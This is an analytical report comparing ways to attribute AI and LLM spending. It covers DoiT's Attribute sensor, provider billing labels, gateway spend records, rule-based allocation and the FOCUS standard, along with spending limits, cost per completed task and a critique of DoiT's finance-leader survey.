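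Attribute's *Know the True Cost of Your AI & LLM Usage* includes an illustrative breakdown of 395,000 calls a day, 62% of them automated, or "non-human". The automated callers include the workflow automation services Make and n8n, the monitoring tool Datadog, and customers' own bots. The rest of the calls come from people using a browser or desktop program. The "non-human" category covers more than AI agents, since a Datadog check that a website is working involves no language model.

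Attribute says this works even when people and programs share an access key, but neither it nor DoiT explains how. The most likely clue is the user agent, a header that contains a program's name and version. Most workflow services include their names there. The sensor could also use the network address or the timing, since requests sent every two seconds all night are unlikely to come from a person. None of these clues is secure, because a program can put any name in the header, and an AI agent that operates a normal web browser would look much like a person. The breakdown should be useful for finding large, openly automated customers, but Fernhill shouldn't rely on it to enforce a ban on bots.

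### Databases, queues and network charges

The same sensor can measure other costs behind an AI feature. Fernhill's search feature queries a database for old cases before it calls the model. The sensor reads the traffic to the database and records which program sent the query. DoiT lists support for several Amazon services, including databases, file storage and message queues, which hold work that one program leaves for another. Solovey also names Kafka and RabbitMQ, two widely used queue systems. The sensor needs a separate reader for each protocol, so it could miss a database that uses an unusual one. DoiT says it analyzes only the protocols that the customer has agreed to.

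A sensor is especially useful for tracing network charges. Cloud providers charge for moving data out to the internet or between zones, which are separate groups of data centers in one region. They may also charge for a NAT gateway, which lets private servers reach the internet. Solovey says the bill doesn't show which program sent the data. A sensor on the sending machine can record this directly.

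OpenTelemetry's free, open-source eBPF sensor already does part of this job. According to the project's *Network metrics*, it can count the bytes that pass between programs and between zones. By default, its figures for zones show only the cluster and the two zones, so an engineer would have to add more detail to find the program responsible. The count also includes each message's headers. Even so, a company worried mainly about network charges could use the sensor instead of buying Attribute.

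### What the product can do about high costs

DoiT's sales page describes pausing keys and switching models, but the documentation describes more modest features. Customers can set conditions for an alert, such as the type and severity of unusual spending, and receive the alert in Slack. Attribute's Slack app can also trigger actions, but DoiT doesn't specify which ones.

The documented permissions fit DoiT's promise of read-only access, which does not allow Attribute to pause a key. The OpenAI key that DoiT requests has read access to usage data, and the Anthropic keys cannot change an organization's settings. DoiT's service description states that Attribute "reports cost; it does not change running infrastructure". DoiT may offer the controls through another product, or its engineers may connect Attribute to a customer's gateway. A company that wants automatic limits should ask DoiT to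 demonstrate them and find out what extra permissions they require.

A pause could also cut off the wrong customers at a company like Fernhill. If the refund agent went into a loop and the software paused the key it uses, the bank and the clinics would lose their AI features along with the retailer, because all three customers depend on that key. To stop only the refund agent, Fernhill would have to give it a separate key or block it at the gateway.

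## The case for labels, gateway records and providers' own data

Giving each agent its own key would also help Fernhill divide its bill, because model providers and gateways can report spending by key. Companies have several ways like this to divide AI costs without a sensor, and the strong argument for them is that the software making a request already has the information needed to assign its cost. When the bank clerk clicks "draft reply", the drafting program already has the bank's account number and can send it with the request. A sensor has to find that number in the network traffic and then work out which model call it belongs to.

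The refund agent is an even better example. A sensor may be unable to trace its costs to a customer, but the agent must open the retailer's records to process a refund, so its code then has the retailer's number and can attach it to every call.

The other argument is that a cost labeled in a provider's own records is part of the bill, because the provider calculates its invoice from those records. Figures from a sensor or a gateway are estimates that someone has to match with the bill afterwards. Braverman (2026), in *Invoice-Grade Attribution on Amazon Bedrock with Agentgateway*, calls attribution "invoice-grade" when the label reaches the provider's billing data. Braverman, who runs AI infrastructure at a regulated company, argues that finance departments check spending against what AWS charges and have little use for anything else.

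### What the providers record

Amazon Bedrock has the most options. According to AWS's *IAM principal attribution*, Bedrock can break down costs by user or role without changes to the programs that call it. Fernhill would have to create a new cost report with the caller identity option switched on, since AWS doesn't add this information to existing reports. The breakdown first worked only on Bedrock's original endpoint, the web address that accepts requests. AWS announced in August 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, that it also works on the newer one.

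The feature partly addresses DoiT's objection that added code misses whatever engineers forgot to wrap. If Fernhill's forgotten test script has its own role, that role will appear in AWS's cost report. The script would stay hidden only if it used the same role as the gateway. In Classmethod's trial, the report identified individual employees and the particular server that made a call.

But a role normally stands for a program or an employee, and Fernhill wants to separate costs by customer. One solution is an application inference profile, a tagged entry in Bedrock that points to a single model. The program calls the profile instead of the model, and AWS applies the profile's tags to the cost. Fernhill would need nine profiles to separate three customers and three workloads, and another nine whenever it added a model or moved to a new version. With 200 customers, it would need 600 for each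 model. AWS's *Application inference profiles* says the number can grow quickly and recommends projects instead. One project can cover many models, but it works only on the newer endpoint.

One advantage profiles have over a sensor is that a company can require them. A post on AWS re:Post, Amazon's community site for technical questions, contains policies that block any call made without a tagged profile. Under such a policy, the test script would fail the next time it ran, and its owner would have to come forward.

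Fernhill can also attach up to 16 labels to each request, such as the customer, the feature and the refund number. If Fernhill has turned logging on, AWS writes these labels to a log, but it never includes them on the bill. Each log entry includes the token counts, so Fernhill could work out the cost of a single drafted reply, or discover that the refund agent had sent nearly the same request four hundred times in one night. AWS extended this method to more kinds of call in May 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*, 2026), but it still doesn't work on the newer endpoint.

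However, these detailed costs are estimates. Fernhill has to multiply the tokens by AWS's rates itself, and AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging* warns that the result leaves out discounts, batch prices and reserved capacity unless the company adds them. Suppose Fernhill has a 4% discount and its log adds up to $25,000 at list prices. AWS would charge $24,000. Fernhill could lower every customer's figure by 4%, but only if the discount applies equally to all its models and kinds of token.

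AWS advises companies to match the log with the bill by request number, but states on the same page that the cost report has no request numbers. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* supports the second statement. Fernhill could therefore compare its log with the bill only by daily totals for each model and kind of token.

The other large providers offer fewer methods. The table shows the most direct way for Fernhill to separate its customers on each.

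| Provider | What Fernhill would set up | What it could then see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Tagged profiles, projects or credentials | Billed cost by tag, per hour or day | No billed cost for a single request |
| Google Cloud | A label on each request | Billed cost by label, usually within a day | No billing labels on reserved capacity |
| OpenAI | A project or key for each customer | Cost by project or key, per day | No grouping by custom label |
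| Anthropic | A workspace or key for each customer | Cost by workspace or key | No costs for its Priority Tier in the older cost report |

Google's method is the simplest because the program adds a label to an ordinary request, and the label goes straight to the billing system. However, Google Cloud's *Custom metadata labels* specifies that billing ignores the labels, without an error message, when a company uses capacity it has reserved. Google also allows only 1,000 different values for each kind of label over the lifetime of a billing account, and may drop the label without notice if a company exceeds that. That limit doesn't matter to Fernhill, but a company with 1,200 customers could lose its whole breakdown of costs by customer.

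OpenAI and Anthropic base their reports mostly on API keys. OpenAI's *Costs* lists project, user, key and type of charge among the ways to group a day's spending. Fernhill could give its gateway nine OpenAI keys, one for each combination of customer and workload, and set it to use the matching key for each request. With thousands of customers, managing the keys would take a lot of work.

Anthropic's older cost report groups costs by workspace, a division of a company's account. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* recommends a newer service that can also group costs by API key. Anthropic's token counts appear unusually quickly, normally within five minutes, and can be broken down into intervals as short as one minute, so an engineer could notice the refund agent's loop on the night it happened.

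### Whether a label can pass through a gateway

None of this would help Fernhill much if DoiT were right about gateways. In August 2026, Heinemann wrote in *DoiT Becomes Founding Member of the Tokenomics Foundation* that "No tag survives the hop through a gateway", and argued that every billing tool therefore treats the gateway as the consumer.

This describes a real problem, and Fernhill has it. But AWS documents a way around it that uses session tags, which are labels attached to temporary credentials. For the bank clerk's reply, it would work like this:

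1. The drafting program sends its request to the gateway with a signed login token that identifies the bank.
2. The gateway checks the token and asks AWS for temporary credentials for its usual Bedrock role, with the labels "customer: bank" and "workload: drafting".
3. AWS issues the credentials, and the gateway keeps them to use again for the bank's next draft.
4. The gateway sends the request to Bedrock with those credentials, and Bedrock records the cost under both labels.
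5. The labels appear in AWS's cost report, usually within a day.

Fernhill would first have to allow session tags on the role and activate the labels in the account that pays the bill. AWS doesn't apply labels to earlier costs, so last month's bill would stay undivided.

The result would be enough to show Fernhill its main problem. Suppose the retailer actually cost Fernhill $17,000, of which $14,000 was for Bedrock and $3,000 for the GPU cluster. The labeled bill would show the $14,000, most of it under the refund agent. Even if Fernhill then split the cluster's $6,000 equally, it would still calculate a cost of $16,000 for the retailer, which pays $15,000. The loss would appear to be $1,000 instead of $2,000, but Fernhill would know which customer and which program to investigate.

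Braverman added this method to agentgateway, an open-source gateway, and described it two weeks after Heinemann's announcement. Before the change, agentgateway gave AWS a random session name, so all callers who shared a role appeared on the bill as one identity. Now an engineer can set fixed labels for each route or have the gateway read them from each request. The same identity appears in AWS's security log, so investigators can trace a suspicious call to the person behind it.

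Heinemann was therefore wrong to say that no tag survives, because one can if the gateway supports session tags and someone has configured them. Before writing the feature, Braverman looked at other gateways and found none that could put a label chosen by the company on the AWS bill. Braverman had an interest in that finding, but the finding suggests that DoiT's description was accurate in August for most Bedrock customers with a ready-made gateway. A company that runs its own gateway needs only a few lines of code to add session tags, and AWS publishes a sample.

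The claim was even weaker on Google Cloud. Braverman notes that agentgateway already passed on whatever labels a program put in its request to Google, and that Google's billing system received them. But the gateway couldn't yet check that the labels were true.

Session tags have practical limits. AWS restricts how often a gateway can request new credentials, so the gateway has to reuse them. The labels stay the same until the credentials expire, and a bug that used the bank's credentials for the retailer's request would charge the retailer's usage to the bank. The cost report also grows with the number of label combinations. With four kinds of token, Fernhill's nine combinations would produce up to 36 lines a day, and a company with 500 customers and three workloads could have 6,000. AWS recommends labels with few values, such as teams, and Braverman suggests labeling individual users only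 where the company needs it.

Deciding what to do when a label is missing is harder. Agentgateway rejects the request before it reaches Bedrock, because nobody can add the label later. That keeps the accounts complete, but a small mistake in the drafting program would stop the bank's clerks from drafting replies. Most companies would probably rather leave a little spending unlabeled than have an outage. Fernhill could reject unlabeled requests during testing and let them through, with an alert, once customers depend on the feature.

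### The gateway's own records

A gateway can also keep its own spending records, whatever the provider supports. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, issues a "virtual key" to each program, team or customer, and uses the company's real provider key when it forwards their requests. According to LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking*, the record for each request includes the virtual key, team, customer, any labels, tokens and cost.

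Virtual keys let Fernhill label requests from software it can't edit. An engineer can attach default labels to a key, and every request made with that key then has them. The program only has to let Fernhill set the address and the key. But if one purchased program serves all three customers, its key won't show which customer a request was for.

That requires each request to identify the customer. The *Customer Management* feature in LiteLLM 1.111 lets a program keep a single key and send the customer's identity with each request. It has three levels, for the customer's organization, a team within it and an individual member. Fernhill could record the bank, its complaints department and the clerk without creating new keys.

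A name in a request is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. LiteLLM warns that people who hold a key can avoid having their spending tracked by entering someone else's name. The risk is small at Fernhill as long as its own programs fill in the name, but would be serious if the retailer could send requests directly. Safer gateways take the identity from a login token they have checked. LangChain's gateway records the caller's identity itself and discards any attempt by the caller to change it.

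LiteLLM calculates costs from a list of model prices, so its totals can differ from the invoice. It logs a warning when a request has used tokens but the calculated cost is zero, which usually means that a price is missing from the list. If a model is unavailable and the gateway sends the request to another, Fernhill would have to group the records by the model the program originally asked for. Otherwise, the drafting program's costs would be split between two entries.

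Fernhill's three workloads also reach the small text-sorting model through the gateway, so the gateway can count the tokens each customer sent to that model, which the Bedrock bill can't show. Heinemann argued that no SDK can see inside a shared GPU, and that is a fair point about the chip's memory and working time. But the token counts would still give Fernhill a better basis for dividing the $6,000 than an equal split. Neither token counts nor a sensor would determine who should pay for the hours when the cluster was idle.

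A gateway records only what goes through it. AWS's *Best practices for cost attribution* recommends closing that gap with access policies that let only the gateway's role call Bedrock. Fernhill would then need to add labels in only one place. AWS also advises against leaving labeling to individual developers, because the resulting gaps are difficult to fix later. DoiT criticizes tags on much the same grounds, but AWS concludes that companies should have a shared program add the labels.

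### Labels in the program's code

Someone still has to pass the customer's number from the clerk's click to the gateway, which is most of the work. At Fernhill, the web server that receives the click might call a second program, which calls a third, which calls the model. If any of them drops the number, the gateway receives a request with no customer attached.

OpenTelemetry, the open format in which Attribute's sensor also sends its data, has a standard way to pass labels between programs, called baggage. The first program puts "customer: bank" in a header, and each later program copies the header into the requests it makes. OpenTelemetry's libraries can copy it automatically. According to LiteLLM's *Request Tags for Spend Tracking*, the gateway can turn values from this header into labels in its spending records. A company that already uses OpenTelemetry to find faults in its software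 may therefore have most of the code it needs.

OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which give standard names to details such as the model, the type of operation and the numbers of input and output tokens. A company can switch between monitoring tools that use the same names without rewriting its programs. Google's request log already includes one of the names, "gen_ai.operation.name". The conventions don't supply the name of Fernhill's customer, so an engineer has to add it, ideally written the same way in every program, since a report will treat "Bank" and "bank" as two customers.

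Agents need more care because one task can involve many programs. AWS recommends giving each task an identifier that goes with every model call, tool call and handoff to another agent. Without it, a company can see what each agent costs but not what the finished task costs, and it can miss the cost of agents passing work to one another. AWS places this practice on the third of its five levels. Companies at the second level use standard tags, but the tags have gaps and provide little information about individual customers. So even AWS, which promotes labels, doesn't expect a company to get costs per customer just by choosing a set of tags.

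The work of adding labels depends mainly on how many programs a company has. Fernhill has three workloads, one gateway and engineers who wrote the code. They could probably add customer labels in days, and they would understand exactly what each label meant. They would also avoid installing software with access to every process on their servers. A bank with four hundred old programs, many from vendors that no longer exist, would face years of work, so it would have a much better reason to try a sensor.

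Labels on model calls also leave out the ordinary computing around those calls. Fernhill's search feature uses a database that all three customers share, and neither the Bedrock records nor the gateway's log shows how much each customer used it. Engineers could label the database queries too, but they would then be instrumenting the whole system by hand. Attribute has a clearer advantage for these costs than for token costs.

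### Rules applied after the bill arrives

Some FinOps tools try to avoid both labels and sensors. Finout's Virtual Tags let a company write rules that sort charges into groups after the billing data arrives. A rule might assign all charges under a certain account or key to the search team. Vantage, another cost-tracking company, released a preview of a token allocation feature in February 2026.

Rules of this kind need no change to any program, and a company can apply them to past months, which it can't do with labels from AWS. The rules also help to clean up labels, for instance by merging "Bank" and "bank". For Fernhill, a rule could work well if each customer or workload already had a separate key.

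But a rule can use only the information it receives. If every line of Fernhill's Bedrock bill has the same role and no labels, no rule can identify the bank's share. Fernhill would have to divide the cost by some other measure, such as each customer's number of requests. If the bank made 40% of the requests, the retailer 35% and the clinics 25%, Fernhill would assign the retailer $8,400 of the $24,000 instead of the $14,000 it actually used. Even after adding the retailer's full $3,000 share of the GPU cluster, Fernhill would think it earned $3,600 a month on a customer that actually loses it $2,000.

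The error arises because the refund agent's requests are much longer than the clerk's. Counting tokens instead of requests would correct most of it, but Fernhill can get each customer's token count only from labels, a gateway's log or a sensor. Rules are therefore convenient for organizing data from the other methods but can't adequately replace them.

### A common format for token costs

A company that uses several providers has to combine very different reports. Bedrock uses tags, OpenAI uses projects, Anthropic uses workspaces, and they count cached tokens differently. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is an open standard intended to solve this problem for technology bills in general. It defines which columns a provider's billing data should have and what each column means.

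AWS already offers its cost data in this format. In January 2026, its reports, including the FOCUS version, began showing the type of Bedrock operation instead of just "Usage" (AWS, 2026). The new entries distinguish, for example, between answers that Bedrock sends all at once and those it sends piece by piece. That may help an engineer, but it doesn't show who made the request.

Extending FOCUS to tokens is one of the main aims of the Tokenomics Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on June 3 that it intended to create the organization, which would help pay for the work on FOCUS. It launched the foundation on August 4 with 30 founding members, including DoiT, Finout, Vantage and large technology buyers such as JPMorganChase. DoiT's Amit Kinha has a seat on the governing board, which first met on July 30.

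Heinemann presented DoiT's membership as a sign that its technology is mature and wrote that Attribute delivers what the foundation is "setting out to standardize". Membership doesn't support that, because Finout and Vantage have the same status and divide costs by different means, and the foundation has not endorsed any method of measurement.

A billing standard works only if the companies that send the bills adopt it. The founding members that the Linux Foundation named in August include Oracle and IBM, but most companies' largest AI bills come from other providers. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and neither are Google Cloud and Microsoft, which were among the early supporters in June. These providers could still adopt the standard without joining, as AWS has done with earlier versions of FOCUS.

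By August the foundation had published plans but no finished standard for tokens. Version 1.4 of FOCUS, which its steering committee approved on June 4, added 47 columns and made it easier to match detailed charges with an invoice. The Linux Foundation left token tracking and providers' list prices to version 1.5, and the August announcement still described token data as planned for "v1.5 and beyond". The foundation also plans shared definitions of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, and a standard way to calculate the cost of serving a customer, measured per call instead of per token.

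If providers adopt the new columns, Fernhill could add up its token costs from several providers without writing a separate program for each. DoiT would benefit too, because it has to match its sensor's records with the same bills. But competitors would find it easier to copy part of what Attribute does today, which is to collect prices and usage from each provider and put them in one form.

The need for a sensor would change less. A common format can standardize where a provider records a customer label, but the provider can't know that a request came from the bank unless Fernhill tells it. Companies that already label their requests would gain the most from FOCUS 1.5, while those that don't would get a more consistently formatted bill that still isn't split by customer.

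## Whether attribution lowers spending, and the case for limits and results

Even a perfectly divided bill might not help Fernhill spend less. If Fernhill had labeled every request from the start, its finance department would still have learned what the refund agent cost only at the end of the month, when the company already owed AWS the money. And if the agent had worked correctly all month, the report wouldn't show whether the refunds were worth the cost.

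Some engineers and vendors therefore care less about attribution than about spending limits and results. They think companies lose the most from spending that nobody stopped and work that wasn't worth its cost, and that dividing the bill more accurately prevents neither. For example, a company with one program and one customer has nothing to divide, but it can still lose thousands of dollars overnight.

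### Two surprise bills

*Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool*, from the Italian cloud consultancy beSharp, describes what happened while beSharp's Damiano Giorgi was testing agents on Amazon Bedrock in February 2026. Giorgi had set a $100 alarm on the test account and checked the bill daily. On February 23, the whole organization's bill for the month was about $140, and the next day AWS reported $56,265.59.

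The bill was high because AWS had counted each token as a thousand tokens, not because the agents had run out of control. Giorgi was using Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, through Bedrock's newer endpoint, and AWS billed $46,337 for 77 billion input tokens. Giorgi's software had counted about 72 million tokens. Giorgi sent AWS the comparison, and AWS corrected the bill within days.

A spending limit would have saved no money here, because the usage wasn't real. A limit that relied on billing data would have shut down a test that cost $3 to $5 a day. The case is better evidence for keeping a second count of tokens, because AWS's budget alarms, forecasts and cost reports all used the same faulty data and failed together.

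A sensor like Attribute's could provide that second count if it reads the token numbers in the provider's replies. But if DoiT used the sensor's figures only to divide the billed total, each customer would get the right share of a bill that was a thousand times too high. To catch such an error, someone would have to compare the two totals and allow for small differences, since Giorgi's count was still about 7% below AWS's after correcting for the error.

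InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reported in July 2026 that a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day. The charge was for real usage by attackers, who had taken access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock. The agency's chatbot used Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and should have cost less than $100, but the keys gave access to every model on Bedrock.

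InfoQ also describes an agent whose operator gave it full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan a hobbyists' computer network. The agent rented five large servers, then ran its setup instructions repeatedly and created duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the charge to $1,894. Online commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

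Attribution would have helped little in either case, since the agency had one chatbot and the operator had one agent. But the two cases don't show how much companies lose this way in general, because both involved credentials with far more access than the task required, which a large company's security team would be more likely to catch.

### Why budget alarms arrive late

Cloud providers collect usage records, apply prices and publish the results in batches, so a request doesn't appear on the bill immediately. AWS updates its billing data at least once a day. Its budget tool, which sends the alarms, updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart.

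The thieves in the agency's case spent an average of about $583 an hour. A 12-hour gap between updates would therefore have cost the agency about $7,000, and any delay in the billing data would have added to the loss. AWS's budget tool can also act automatically, for instance by blocking an account from renting more servers, but it relies on the same late data.

A cost breakdown can take longer still. KodeKloud, which trains engineers, puts the delay for Bedrock costs by user or role at 24 to 48 hours. That is soon enough to charge a department for its usage, but too late to stop an agent the same day. According to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*, Google Cloud generally updates its billing data several times a day and Microsoft Azure usually does so daily. Some AWS discounts don't appear until days or weeks after the month ends.

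### Limits that act sooner

To stop spending in time, a company has to measure something available before the bill arrives, such as the number of tokens or the request itself. The table compares the main options on AWS.

| Control | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use only certain models | Before the call | Doesn't limit use of the permitted models |
| Token limit at the gateway | Before the call | Covers only calls through the gateway |
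| Alarm on Bedrock's request log, with an automatic block | Within minutes | Some spending gets through first |
| Alert when someone rents a large server | Within minutes | Someone has to respond |
| Budget alarm | Up to a day or so later | The money is already gone |

The gateway limit is the most useful for Fernhill. An answer on AWS re:Post explains how to build one. Before forwarding a request, the gateway looks up how many tokens the user has used that day. If the user has reached the limit, the gateway returns an error. Otherwise it sends the request to Bedrock, then increases the user's total by the number of tokens Bedrock reports.

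Because the gateway updates the total only after each reply, requests that arrive together can all pass the check. If a thousand sub-agents each sent a ten-cent request at the same moment, Fernhill could exceed its limit by about $100, a small loss compared with a whole night's spending. A stricter gateway could reserve an estimated amount before each call and correct it afterwards.

Fernhill could also set a limit for each task. If it allowed $2 per refund, an agent that kept repeating a ten-cent request would stop after twenty tries. Without a limit, four hundred tries would cost $40. A monthly limit for the whole company would stop the agent much later and might also cut off the bank's clerks.

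Companies can use Bedrock's log to enforce a spending limit without a gateway. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that costs about $15.50 a month to run and blocks a user in nearly real time. The system depends on AWS recording tokens promptly. In Giorgi's case, AWS's token metrics for the newer endpoint stayed empty for days, so an alarm that relied on them would never have gone off.

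AWS may also be introducing firmer limits. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reported in August that AWS can suspend some new customers who exceed a spend limit. A language model wrote its summary and no person checked it, so customers should read AWS's terms before relying on such a limit.

A good limit requires some of the same information as attribution, because the gateway can't stop the refund agent and leave the drafting feature running unless it can distinguish their requests. But a limit requires only a rough running total for each program. That is much easier to produce than a fair division of the bill, which involves deciding who should pay for a cached product manual or an idle GPU.

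HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale* introduces a system of this kind at the software company Jamf by listing three questions that managers ask before giving more staff access to AI: what each person spends, whether they can cap that spending without slowing engineers down, and whether the productivity gains justify the cost. Attribution lets managers answer only the first question.

### The cost of a finished task

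To judge whether AI work is worth its cost, a company can calculate the cost per completed task. This is the total spent on all attempts, including failures and the staff time needed to repair them, divided by the number of tasks finished correctly.

Suppose Fernhill compares two models for 1,000 refunds. When a model fails, an employee has to complete the refund by hand, which costs $4.

| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
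|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Refunds completed by the model | 600 | 950 |
| Total model cost | $200 | $500 |
| Staff cost for the rest | $1,600 | $200 |
| Total cost per completed refund | $1.80 | $0.70 |

The cheaper model would cut the AI bill by $300 but raise Fernhill's total costs by $1,100. An attribution report would show only the $300 saving. Fernhill would also have to check that the completed refunds were correct, since an agent can close a case after refunding the wrong amount.

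Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied how the tokens an agent uses relate to its success. They ran eight models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming issues with tests that check each solution. Each model tried each problem four times, for 16,000 runs in total.

The thirtyfold difference between runs that Elastic cited also appears in this study, but only as an extreme. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Fernhill should therefore expect the cost of an ordinary task to vary by a factor of two or so between runs, and set its limits high enough to allow for that.

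Spending more didn't reliably produce better work. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The comparison is between runs on the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the result.

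The models also used more tokens on problems they couldn't solve. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed on another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used on average less than half a million more tokens on the failures, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when to stop. This supports a limit on each task, although they didn't test whether stopping runs with high token use early would save money without cutting off runs that would have succeeded.

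The cost of a task is hard to predict. Human experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer were only weakly related to token use. The models did little better when asked to predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual tokens was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and all the models tended to underestimate, so an agent's own estimate would make a poor spending limit.

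These models date mostly from 2025, and newer ones may waste less. Coding agents also read far more text than a program that drafts emails. The advice to count results should apply to more models and programs than these numbers do.

A company can sometimes lower the cost of a task by describing it better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared ways of specifying coding tasks and found that careful instructions could substantially reduce token use on some of them. It also found that a cheap trial could help predict the cost of a new task. If Fernhill's refund instructions are vague, rewriting them could save money for all three customers without any attribution.

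### A company that sells measured results

Ascerta, formerly Pay-i, sells software that compares the cost of AI with its results. Salivio (2026) reports in *Ascerta raises USD $18 million in Series A funding* that three former Microsoft executives founded the company in 2024 and that Dell Technologies Capital led its October 2026 funding round. Ascerta started with AI cost management and changed its name as it began to focus on value.

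Pay-i's listing on AWS describes a six-week trial in which each use of AI gets a named business owner and a named technical owner. Engineers connect each agent with one line of code, and the business owners sign targets for what the agent should achieve. A "value policy" then converts each outcome into dollars. For Fernhill, such a policy might value a correct refund at $3, so an agent that completes one for 70 cents would produce a net value of $2.30.

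The result depends heavily on that $3. If a clerk could do the refund for $1, the agent would save Fernhill only 30 cents. Requiring an owner to sign the figure makes someone responsible for it but doesn't make it accurate. A cost report with a signed estimate of value is still better than one with no estimate, because the finance department can see the assumption and challenge it.

Ascerta told Salivio that its customers had, on average, improved their return on AI projects by 47% and cut wasted AI spending by 86%. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Total savings also depend on how much of a company's AI spending was wasted. An 86% cut in waste would lower the company's bill by 8.6% if a tenth of its spending was waste, and by 43% if half was.

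Ascerta's software also tracks costs by person, team and use, so it doesn't replace attribution. Its main difference from Attribute is that it records what the company got for the money.

### DoiT's survey of finance leaders

DoiT's main evidence that companies need better tools is a survey it commissioned from Sapio Research. In February 2026, Sapio surveyed 500 finance leaders in the United States and Britain, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that already spent money on AI. *The AI Spending Data Your Board Is About to Ask You About* (Hubley, 2026) reports that 79% had AI cost overruns in the past year. Only 15% could calculate their return on AI without significant bottlenecks.

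Surprisingly, 89% of companies that rated their own FinOps practices as very mature or leading edge had overruns, with an average overspend of 30.9%. Among companies at an early stage, 69% had overruns and the average was 16.1%.

DoiT offers the full report to people who fill in a form. Neither Hubley's article nor *What 500 finance leaders actually know about their AI spend*, DoiT's page advertising the report, defines an overrun or gives the number of companies in each group. The 4.4-percentage-point margin of error applies to the whole sample. If each group had 100 companies, the margin on the difference between them would be about 11 points, so the 20-point gap probably isn't due to chance.

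DoiT interprets the gap in two ways. After describing AI spending as "less responsive to good governance", Kinha cited the gap to Haranas to explain why DoiT bought Attribute. On this account, existing governance doesn't work well on AI. Hubley argues that mature companies run larger AI programs and notice overruns that others miss, which would mean that governance is working by revealing problems.

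The survey can't show that governance fails, because it doesn't show what the same companies would have spent without governance. A mature company that overspent by 31% might otherwise have overspent by 50%. Companies may also have improved their governance because of an earlier overrun.

Hubley's point about larger programs is plausible, since a company that is expanding AI quickly will find its costs harder to predict and have more reason to hire FinOps staff. The survey evidence for this is mixed. Overruns were slightly more common at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees than at larger ones, 81% against 76%, even though the larger companies had bigger AI budgets. But a large company can have a small AI program. To test the explanation, DoiT would have to compare mature and immature companies that spend similar amounts on AI.

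Better measurement could also explain the difference in how often companies report overruns. If early-stage companies really overran as often as mature ones but missed about 22% of their overruns, they would report the 69% that Sapio found. Companies could easily miss an overrun when AI costs are included in a general cloud bill. They are less likely to miss one when they get a separate invoice from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the finance department can see the total even if no one has broken it down.

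Budgets may matter more than measurement tools. A company can't exceed an AI budget it never set, and companies with mature practices are more likely to have set one. The national results fit this explanation. In the United States, 80% of companies had formal AI budgets, compared with 67% in Britain, and American companies reported more overruns.

The maturity ratings are also unreliable. Among top executives, 93% called their organization mature or better, compared with 60% of managers. Hubley treats this as two views of the same organization, but the published method doesn't mention interviewing two people at each company. If executives rate their companies more highly and also hear about more overruns, maturity and overruns would be correlated in the survey even if neither affected the other.

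Hubley's explanation, with formal budgets added, seems more likely than Kinha's, but it weakens the case for Attribute as a way to lower costs. Hubley partly concedes this: "Maturity surfaces problems. It does not prevent them". When the finance leaders named barriers to calculating their return, 37% said finance and engineering defined success differently and 36% mentioned a lack of clear attribution. Hubley recommends agreeing on a definition of success before buying a measurement platform, which is close to Ascerta's argument.

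Other surveys also found that AI bills often surprise companies, but their figures vary with the question. In SpendHound's *The AI Spend Report* (2026), 46% of 172 finance and procurement leaders had exceeded their 2025 AI budget. Harness found that 72% of organizations had an unexpected AI cost spike or surprise bill in the past year. A company can have a surprise bill and still finish the year within its budget. SpendHound and Harness both sell tools for managing spending, so they, like DoiT, benefit from finding a problem.

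### DoiT's answer: earlier warnings

DoiT's best reply is that Attribute does more than divide last month's bill. Kinha told Haranas that DoiT didn't want to help customers understand their bills only "when the damage was done". If the sensor can identify the refund agent while it is still repeating a step, an engineer can fix the agent that night.

The Harness survey supports this argument, since 79% of organizations needed at least a day to trace a cost spike to its source, and about a third needed a week. If the faulty refund agent wastes $8,000 a month, or about $267 a night, Fernhill would lose nearly $1,900 if it took a week to find the cause. An alert that identified the agent on the first night could save about $1,600 of that.

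DoiT's example of such an alert is less convincing. In it, a feature launched 45 minutes ago has raised a customer's costs by $44,000, a rate of $1.4 million a day. A similar example on Attribute's own site has the same $44,000 increase, but there the feature launched the previous month. DoiT's example doesn't show how quickly the product can detect a real increase.

An early alert also saves money only if someone responds, because the service, as DoiT documents it, reports costs but doesn't pause keys. At three in the morning, a $2 limit on each refund would help Fernhill more than an alert. The alert would be more useful the next day, when an engineer needs to know which program hit the limit and for which customer. An alert would have done little for the agency in InfoQ's case if the thieves used the stolen keys from their own computers, where the agency had no sensor.

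### What customers report

The published customer accounts are mostly about clearer information, and few mention savings. The most detailed, DoiT's *Comprehensive Cloud Cost Visibility with Zero Tagging*, describes how Akamai used Attribute to divide the cost of a large data-processing system. Akamai's engineers then found and adjusted inefficient services. This probably saved some money, but DoiT gives no figure and doesn't mention AI costs.

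The account is also older than the AI product. The original version, Attribute's *Comprehensive Cloud Cost Visibility with Zero Tagging*, predates the purchase and describes the same work. In both versions, Akamai has not yet finished extending the analysis to the cost of each customer.

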